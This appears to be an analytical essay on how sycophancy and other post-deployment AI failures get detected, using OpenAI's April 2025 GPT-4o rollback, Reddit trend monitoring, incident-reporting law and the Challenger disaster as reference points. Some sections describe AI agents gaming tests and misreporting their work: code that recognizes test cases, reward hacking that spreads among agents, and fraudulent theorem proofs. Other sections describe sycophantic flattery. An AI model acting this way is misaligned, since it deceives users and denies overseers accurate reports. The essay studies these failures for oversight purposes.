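The algorithm sets λ, a number between 0 and 1, from the results of earlier days and raises it when the feature has been above the limit. The monitor issues an alert when the score passes 10. If the null hypothesis is true, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever passes 10 is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs. Tracking several features requires a higher threshold, such as 30 for three features or 640 for 64, to keep the overall chance of a false alert at or below 10%.

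An alert is therefore good evidence that a topic has become at least 5% more common, but it doesn't show how large the increase is or what caused it.

The test is also slow. Suppose a topic jumps from 4% of posts to 6.2% and stays there. The limit is 4.2%, so the score can grow by at most 2% a day and would take at least 117 days to pass 10. Even if every post were about that topic, the score would take four days to pass 10. OpenAI began withdrawing HH three days after its full release, so this monitor could not have replaced the outcry. It is better suited to changes that take months.

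### What the monitor found

Dai, Garcia and colleagues looked back over all three years with a larger set of 128 features. They found that posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both increases appear to start on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The date is approximate because the analysis could place a change only on one of twelve major release dates, and OpenAI had launched ChatGPT's memory feature two weeks earlier. The researchers don't claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the increases.

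They then ran the monitor as if in real time. The alert dates depend on which feature they tracked and how many others they allowed for:

| Feature | Tracked alone | One of 3 | One of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | 20 October 2024 | 29 October 2024 | 17 December 2024 |
| Gratitude toward ChatGPT | 25 October 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
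| Medical and psychological advice | 19 December 2024 | 19 February 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| AI consciousness and sentience | 1 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | 8 March 2025 | 11 April 2025 | 29 May 2025 |

The headline date is 29 October 2024. The features in the last two rows may matter more for the delusional spirals that reporters later described, since many of those involved spirits or a supposedly conscious chatbot. When tracked alone, these features raised alerts in February and March 2025, around the time Altman was getting strange emails from users. They raised alerts only after the rollback when they were tracked as part of a set of 64.

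The study also found 1,332 posts from the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that expressed anger at a product update, unhappiness at losing GPT-4o or distress about missing conversations. The researchers judged that at least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. By comparison, OpenAI's economists reported in September 2025 that companionship and social-emotional issues made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages.

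"At least" slightly overstates the finding, because only 164 of the complaints, or 12%, carried the main labels for therapy or companionship. The other 242 came from a finer search that also counted objections to emotional limits on the models and grief over lost conversations, which a person can feel even if the conversation was about a novel. Still, 12% is more than six times 1.9%. This suggests that people who used ChatGPT for therapy or companionship cared unusually strongly about changes to it. It doesn't mean that OpenAI undercounted emotional use, since the 12% is a share of complaints and the 1.9% is a share of messages.

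### Would the alert have helped?

Dai and colleagues picked the therapy features by hand, already knowing the outcome. Someone in 2024 might have chosen to track programming or cheating at school instead. The researchers' first set of features, learned from posts up to March 2023, included one about ChatGPT as a therapist, but it raised no alert even when tracked alone. They think this was because the feature described later posts too poorly. So someone who had picked the right subject in 2023 and never updated the features would have received no alert.

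A monitor that adjusted for tracking all 64 features would still have flagged emotional reliance in December 2024, as the last column of the table shows. Nobody needed to guess the subject in advance, which partly answers the objection that the result depends on hindsight. But the monitor could also have flagged other features. In the three-year analysis, posts about hallucinations became about eight times as common, those about data leaking between chats became nearly six times as common, and complaints about slow responses also rose. The study doesn't report how many of the 64 features would have raised alerts by December, and if there were twenty, someone would still have had to pick out the one that mattered.

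More emotional use doesn't necessarily mean more harm, and an official who received the October alert could reasonably have taken it as good news. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% were also personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact, over 11 times the rate for all posts.

The frequency of posts also doesn't track the frequency of use. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% over the same three years, probably because coding with ChatGPT had become too ordinary to post about, or because programmers had moved to other forums. Therapy posts could have risen partly because the subject was new. Reddit's users are also younger, whiter, more male and more educated than the general population. However, the results weren't driven by a few enthusiasts, since about half of each day's posts came from people who hadn't posted there before.

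The biggest gap for detecting sycophancy is that none of the 128 features is about flattery. A monitor could have counted complaints about flattery with a word list like the one Noshin and colleagues later used on the same forum, but only if someone had already thought to look for it.

OpenAI also probably would not have learned much from the October alert. The GPT-4o safety report it published in August 2024 already had a section on emotional reliance, which described users whose language suggested they were forming a bond with the model. Altman later said OpenAI had been tracking this kind of use closely "for the past year or so". Newspapers were also writing about AI therapy by late October 2024. The alert would have been more useful to outsiders, who had anecdotes but no evidence of a trend.

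The study is still a good argument for watching public posts, because it needed no access to OpenAI's data and the trend was real. It makes no claim about what anyone should have done with the information. The researchers now run a website that updates the analysis daily. This allows a fairer test, because if the website flags a problem that nobody has yet named, the success can't be attributed to hindsight.

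### Asking the public for reports

Complaints appear on Reddit incidentally, as people talk to one another. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for collecting them. People would report bad experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator would look for patterns over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. In the paper's ChatGPT example, users would submit a transcript and a comment through a form, and a new model would be rolled back if the reports showed it to be dangerously sycophantic.

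Dai, Raji and colleagues use the April 2025 episode as their opening case and call it "lucky" that the fault suited social media. Likes and reposts on X gave a rough indication of how common the problem was. Stories of spiritual delusions also spread, from Reddit to national magazines, but readers saw them as individual tragedies, which are easier to dismiss as exceptions. The researchers suspect this is one reason OpenAI responded less decisively to them. They also acknowledge a simpler reason, that no quick rollback could fix a problem that had built up over weeks.

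How reports are used matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank involved, which has to reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analyzing them together. The US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, by contrast, is designed to look for patterns. After doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men.

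Sycophancy is harder to report than a sore arm or a wrong bank charge, because the person affected may be pleased. The proposal would partly address this by accepting reports from family and friends. In one of its examples, someone writes that the model has been telling their partner for two weeks that the partner is a "chosen one". The person writing is well placed to notice the problem but has no thumbs-down button to press, because the partner is the one using the model.

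Reports can also mislead. Campaigners can flood the system, and many people who are affected will never hear of it. If a newspaper story doubles the share of affected families who write in, reports will double even though the model is no worse. An outside administrator would struggle to correct for this without knowing how many people use each version. OpenAI would know, but it could ignore or hide the results, while nonprofits that run such projects often run out of money. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so the effect of these problems at ChatGPT's scale remains untested.

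### Searching the conversations

The provider can examine conversations directly instead of relying on reports. It knows which version wrote each reply, and it can find flattery that users liked and so might not report. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups conversations with Claude by subject and has Claude label each group, so that staff can discover uses they hadn't anticipated. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied emotional use of ChatGPT in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. OpenAI withdrew o4-mini in June 2025 after a rise in automated content flags, which is evidence that monitoring can lead to a rollback without a public campaign.

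Automated detection of sycophancy itself also looks feasible. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) describes classifiers that judge a chatbot's advice from a single reply. In that study, the rate of a harmful form of sycophancy ranged from 5% to 56% across models, and more capable models tended to have lower rates. The classifiers are meant to warn users, but a company could run them on each new version of its model and compare the results. They don't need the user's message, which gives users some privacy, but a reply about someone's marriage usually reveals a good deal about it. Without the user's message, the classifiers may also be unable to tell deserved agreement from flattery.

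How much privacy users lose depends heavily on what the company is looking for. A random sample of replies is enough to check a new version for flattery, but finding the rare user who is becoming delusional means scanning nearly everything. The people who would benefit most from this scanning are also likely to object to it. On r/ChatGPT, privacy worries came up in therapy posts about twice as often as usual. If those users feel watched, they may say less or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors.

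Sampling conversations for flattery therefore seems easy to justify, and privacy would be a weak reason not to do it. Scanning for crises is a harder choice. In both cases, outsiders depend on the provider to publish what it finds.

### Would the law have required a report?

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents, but the duties in force in 2026 suit sudden disasters better than flattery.

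California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. There are four kinds:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
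- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

HH fits none of the types of incident that the law requires companies to report. It flattered its users but didn't deceive OpenAI, which could still withdraw it in about a day. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without supervision in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control. Even if flattery contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, the law would probably not require a report.

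CalMatters (2025) reports that critics complain the definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out disinformation and discrimination. Members of the public can submit reports through a portal run by Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, but they have to explain why the incident qualifies, and the office can decline to review a report. The reports are exempt from public records law. The first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027.

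The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines as 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, "mental or physical". One person's psychosis could therefore require a report, even if the model contributed only indirectly. A user ending up in hospital after HH praised them for stopping their medication would probably meet this threshold, provided that GPT-4o counted as a model with systemic risk and OpenAI had reason to suspect a link. Flattery that led to no serious harm probably wouldn't meet it.

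A separate reporting duty under the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says this duty should create an early warning system for "potentially harmful patterns", which is what is needed to detect a slow failure. But a general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system. The EU has also postponed the main high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit decisions to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so the reporting duty probably has little effect yet.

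| Duty | Would HH's flattery alone require a report? | Would one known case of serious mental harm? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Probably not | Probably yes, within 15 days |
| EU, high-risk systems | No | Not for a general chatbot |

The AI Office is still working out how to use its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that the Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not formally reported a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article also said that the Act isn't entirely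 clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) finds that OpenAI's incident involving Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be.

Even a clear rule would have made little difference in April 2025, because OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for psychological distress. The company would have learned of an injury only if the user, a relative or a journalist had reported it.

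## How far does the episode generalize to other AI failures?

Users exposed the April update within a weekend because several things made it unusually easy to complain about:

- The change was abrupt.
- A single reply could show it.
- Users had something to compare it with, such as last week's ChatGPT or strangers' screenshots.
- Enough of the people who saw it disliked it.
- OpenAI could reverse it in about a day.

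The last condition affects whether complaints do any good, and the others affect how quickly complaints arrive. All five come from one episode, so they are a rough guide at best. They also leave out the size of the change, which set HH apart from the March version.

Other kinds of failure meet fewer of the conditions:

| Failure | Abrupt? | Does one output show it? | Is there a comparison? | Does the person who sees it mind? | Can the provider reverse it? |
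|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April update | Yes | Yes | Yes | Enough people did | Yes, in about a day |
| Slow drift in tone | No | Rarely | Only with much older versions | Often not | Yes, but users may be attached to it |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | Yes | It shows a flag, but not the cause | Yes, for OpenAI | At least one user did | Yes |
| Agent that misreports its work | Not necessarily | Not to a user who can't check | Yes, with logs or independent tests | Yes, once they find out | The model, but not the finished work |
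| Cheating that spreads among agents | Fairly | Yes, to someone who reads the code | Yes, with hidden tests | Depends who is looking | Partly |

### A slow drift in tone

OpenAI's notes on GPT-4o suggest how a model could become more agreeable without anyone objecting. In August 2024, OpenAI announced an update that users "tend to prefer", but couldn't say exactly what was different. In November, the model's writing became more natural and better tailored to its audience. In January 2025, it became "a bit more enthusiastic" with emojis, and in March it used fewer emojis but seemed better at understanding what people meant. The notes don't establish that flattery rose with each update, but each change sounds pleasant enough that few people would complain about it.

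A user could notice the drift by rereading old conversations, but would need a reason to look. New users would have no old conversations to reread. The provider can detect the drift much more easily if it compares each new version with a fixed older one, not just with the previous one.

Suppose undeserved praise starts at 10% of replies and rises by one percentage point with each update. A reviewer who compares 680 replies from each version with 680 from the previous one has less than a 10% chance of detecting any given increase, not much above the 5% false-alarm rate. If the reviewer compares each version with the original instead, the chance of detecting a difference is about 80% by the fifth update and over 99% by the tenth. Outsiders can make that comparison only while the original is still available.

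A sudden change can also last for weeks if a single answer doesn't reveal it. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking time and took 25 days to restore it. People who chose that setting would presumably have minded, but it is hard to tell from one answer that the model should have thought for longer. OpenAI hasn't said how it found the mistake, so some users may have complained early on.

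### The o4-mini rollback

In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to o4-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, after a rise in automated content flags rather than an outcry. The company had meant the update to improve the length of the model's responses.

A content flag presumably marks material that a filter judges to break OpenAI's rules, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't define the term. The announcement also doesn't give the size of the increase or explain whether the model was writing worse material or the filter was wrongly flagging harmless text.

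A comment in the forum thread *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot* (2025) illustrates why users might not have exposed the fault. The commenter had asked the model to rewrite its own output, and the request kept getting flagged. The commenter gave up on the conversation and suspected the model only after seeing OpenAI's announcement. People whose requests get flagged will often assume they asked for something wrong. OpenAI could see flags rising across many conversations soon after a release, which pointed to the new version.

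The o4-mini case is a hopeful but limited precedent. OpenAI was already counting content flags when o4-mini went wrong, but it wasn't counting flattery in April. Praising a bad business plan doesn't break a content rule, so the same monitor would probably have missed most of what was wrong with HH.

### An agent that misreports its work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running tests, and then reports what it did. A shop owner who can't program might ask one to fix an error in the shop's checkout page. The agent could write code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected totals, then report that it has fixed the error and that all the tests pass.

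The owner would mind being misled, which makes this case different from flattery. But the message looks the same whether or not it is true, so a screenshot wouldn't show that it was false. The trouble may appear weeks later, when a customer gets the wrong total, and by then the owner may well blame something else. A million people could receive false reports like this without anyone having grounds to complain.

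Other people could catch it. A programmer could read the code, and the company running the agent could compare its report with a log of its actions. The developer could also test the model before release on tasks where it knows the truth, as OpenAI did when it found that GPT-6.1 Astra reported its actions less truthfully than its predecessor. They would have to catch the problem early, because withdrawing the model later wouldn't repair the shop's checkout page.

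Users' ratings could make the problem worse, as they did in April. A user who can't check the agent's work will probably prefer "I fixed it" to "I couldn't fix it, because one of your tests is wrong". If a developer uses those ratings as a reward, it will train the agent to give false reports.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

When agents work in teams, a fault can also pass from one to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not write code just to satisfy the tests, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

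In some experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check had labeled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model in the study, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of the Luna agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

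The cheating wasn't hard to detect by reading the code, though someone who looked only at the "accepted" label would have missed it. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat, although nearly all of them saw it labeled as rejected. In April, the main difficulty was getting OpenAI to take the fault seriously, and once it did, a rollback removed the faulty model. In this case, the reviewer had already rejected the cheat, but it stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it.

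Agents could report problems themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but after a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents still cheated if the record had already accepted the earlier cheat, compared with 20% if the record left it unlabeled. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so correcting the record later was much less effective than never accepting the cheat.

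Handing the work to a new agent worked better. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, even though that problem's record was empty. New agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, not far above the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat accepted.

These percentages don't apply directly to agents doing real work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. But The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes something similar in a less artificial setting, where a group of agents was proving theorems. One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. A shared library automatically stored every proof that passed the checker, so agents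 looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs, and the group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems. Vaid cites what appears to be the same study as a case in which agents reported the cheating but had no way to stop it.

### Did OpenAI learn to accept flattery?

An organization can also notice a fault and gradually stop seeing it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She developed the idea to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping between segments of the booster rockets. Hours before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against flying below 53°F. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

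Vaughan found from the records that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it. She had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" who ignored the rules, she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle, describes in one chapter how such a procedure can go wrong. Vaughan wrote most of that chapter, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The shuttle's designers hadn't expected gas to erode the O-rings, so the first erosion violated the specification. Engineers studied it and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and NASA kept flying.

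That decision set a precedent, and NASA took later erosion as evidence that the joint was working as predicted. When worse erosion also did no harm, engineers widened the range they considered safe. The Board compares this to "an elastic waistband", and in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Several trouble-free launches usually followed each incident, which seemed to show that it was safe to keep flying. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights, gas got past the first O-ring and reached the second. NASA treated this as a serious warning at first, but later reclassified it as a weak one.

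Some of OpenAI's conduct fits this account. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and users had complained about the March version. If the A/B test compared HH with that version, as it probably did, the baseline was already too flattering, which would have made HH look less excessive than it was.

OpenAI's managers also overruled a warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable* reports that the Model Behavior team advised against releasing HH because it was too sycophantic. This is a stronger claim than the Times's report that HH "felt off". OpenAI's testers had no sycophancy score to set against the A/B results, much as the Challenger engineers had too little data to persuade NASA's managers.

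After the rollback, on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that users now had a version "with more balanced responses". This was the March version, which Altman had criticized five days earlier. It was more balanced than HH, but a company that judges each model against a worse one can end up with a looser standard than it started with.

The case against the comparison is stronger, at least for HH. At NASA, engineers recorded each departure from the specification, and a formal review accepted it. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no test that recorded breaches, so its staff couldn't have grown used to bad scores. The testers who disliked HH had evidently not grown used to its manner either. Overruling a warning is also not in itself normalization. *Risk in the rules*, in Times Higher Education, quotes Vaughan arguing that the focus on managers after the disaster obscured the years in which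 engineers and managers together came to accept the fault.

OpenAI also corrected the fault in days, while NASA flew with eroding O-rings for years. But unlike the O-rings, ChatGPT's replies were visible to the public, and public ridicule probably hurried the rollback. The quick correction is therefore weak evidence of how much flattery OpenAI's staff would have tolerated if nobody outside had noticed.

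The release of HH looks more like a blind spot than normalized deviance. Normalized deviance fits the March version somewhat better, because after users complained about that model, OpenAI kept it and later returned to it. But it is unclear whether anyone at the company reviewed the model's flattery and judged it acceptable.

Now that OpenAI has sycophancy scores, it may be at greater risk of gradually accepting worse ones. If it checks only that each new model scores about as well as the last, a series of small declines could pass. A fixed limit on sycophancy would guard against this.

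### A working feedback loop, or only the conspicuous part?

Lambert takes a more optimistic view. He thinks OpenAI handled the response "very well", and that people will cite its account as one of the best summaries of how companies decide to release such models. He also credits the company with publishing a Model Spec. Because the spec already prohibited sycophancy, outsiders had a standard to judge HH by. Lambert wonders whether HH was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

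Willison was "delighted" with OpenAI's second explanation, which reminded him of a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. OpenAI wrote that its evaluations won't catch everything, and that for subtle issues such as changes in tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems".

The best argument for this view is that people can only write tests for failures they have thought of, while hundreds of millions of users will try things nobody thought of. If a company can reverse a mistake in a day and then add a test for it, a few bad days may do less harm than delaying every update for months. Much ordinary software improves this way. The argument is weaker when the harm is permanent. If someone stopped taking medication on Saturday because ChatGPT encouraged it, the rollback on Tuesday may have come too late.

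Adler and Koyejo are more pessimistic. Koyejo told Goldman that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that fully addressing sycophancy would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models. Adler feared that training would remove only obvious sycophancy. Their view gained support when The New York Times later wrote that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening", as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

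On the pessimistic view, complaints lead a company to remove whatever people complain about, which may not be what hurts them. This happened to some extent in April, when OpenAI restored a version that was still sycophantic, but too mildly to cause another outcry.

Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the change on purpose and reversed it only because of the reaction. He is probably right to reject this view of the motive, but an honest mistake can also go uncorrected if nobody complains.

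The April episode doesn't settle the disagreement, because both sides would expect users to catch a model as blatantly sycophantic as HH. Less obvious failures are more informative. The o4-mini rollback supports the optimists, while the pessimists can cite the rise in emotional reliance, which Dai and colleagues' Reddit monitor could have flagged six months before the outcry. The feedback loop seems to work well for faults that annoy people or that the company already counts, but it works badly for faults that people enjoy, which usually include sycophancy.

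### Failures that nobody noticed

The April 2025 episode shows that a model with an obvious fault can pass a leading company's checks, that users in a trial can prefer such a model, and that complaints can help reverse a release within days. We can't tell from one case how often complaints work, because failures that nobody noticed are missing from the record.

As an invented example, suppose companies release 100 faulty updates, 20 with obvious faults and 80 with subtle ones. If people catch 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones, they catch 18 and 8 respectively. Someone who studied those 26 cases would find that 69% were obvious, when the true share was 20%, and might well conclude that AI failures are usually easy to see.

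For the same reason, silence after a release can be poor evidence that the model is fine. Suppose an update has a 20% chance of having a certain fault. If the fault would cause an outcry within a month 90% of the time, a month without one reduces that chance to about 2%. If it would cause an outcry only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. NASA made a similar mistake when it treated each safe return as evidence that eroded O-rings were safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that "accidents are not always preceded by a wake-up call".

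One way to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered is to search by two independent methods and see how much their findings overlap. If complaints reveal 20 faults, audits reveal 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about five remain undiscovered. But this estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same faults, as they might miss flattery if it pleases auditors as well as users.

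A more reliable method is to plant faults and count how many people report them. Vaid could tell how many agents stayed silent about the faulty test because every problem had one. A company could do the same by giving volunteers versions of a chatbot with known amounts of flattery. Bo and colleagues' study of students repairing programs was a small experiment of this kind, and most of the students did not notice the agreeableness.
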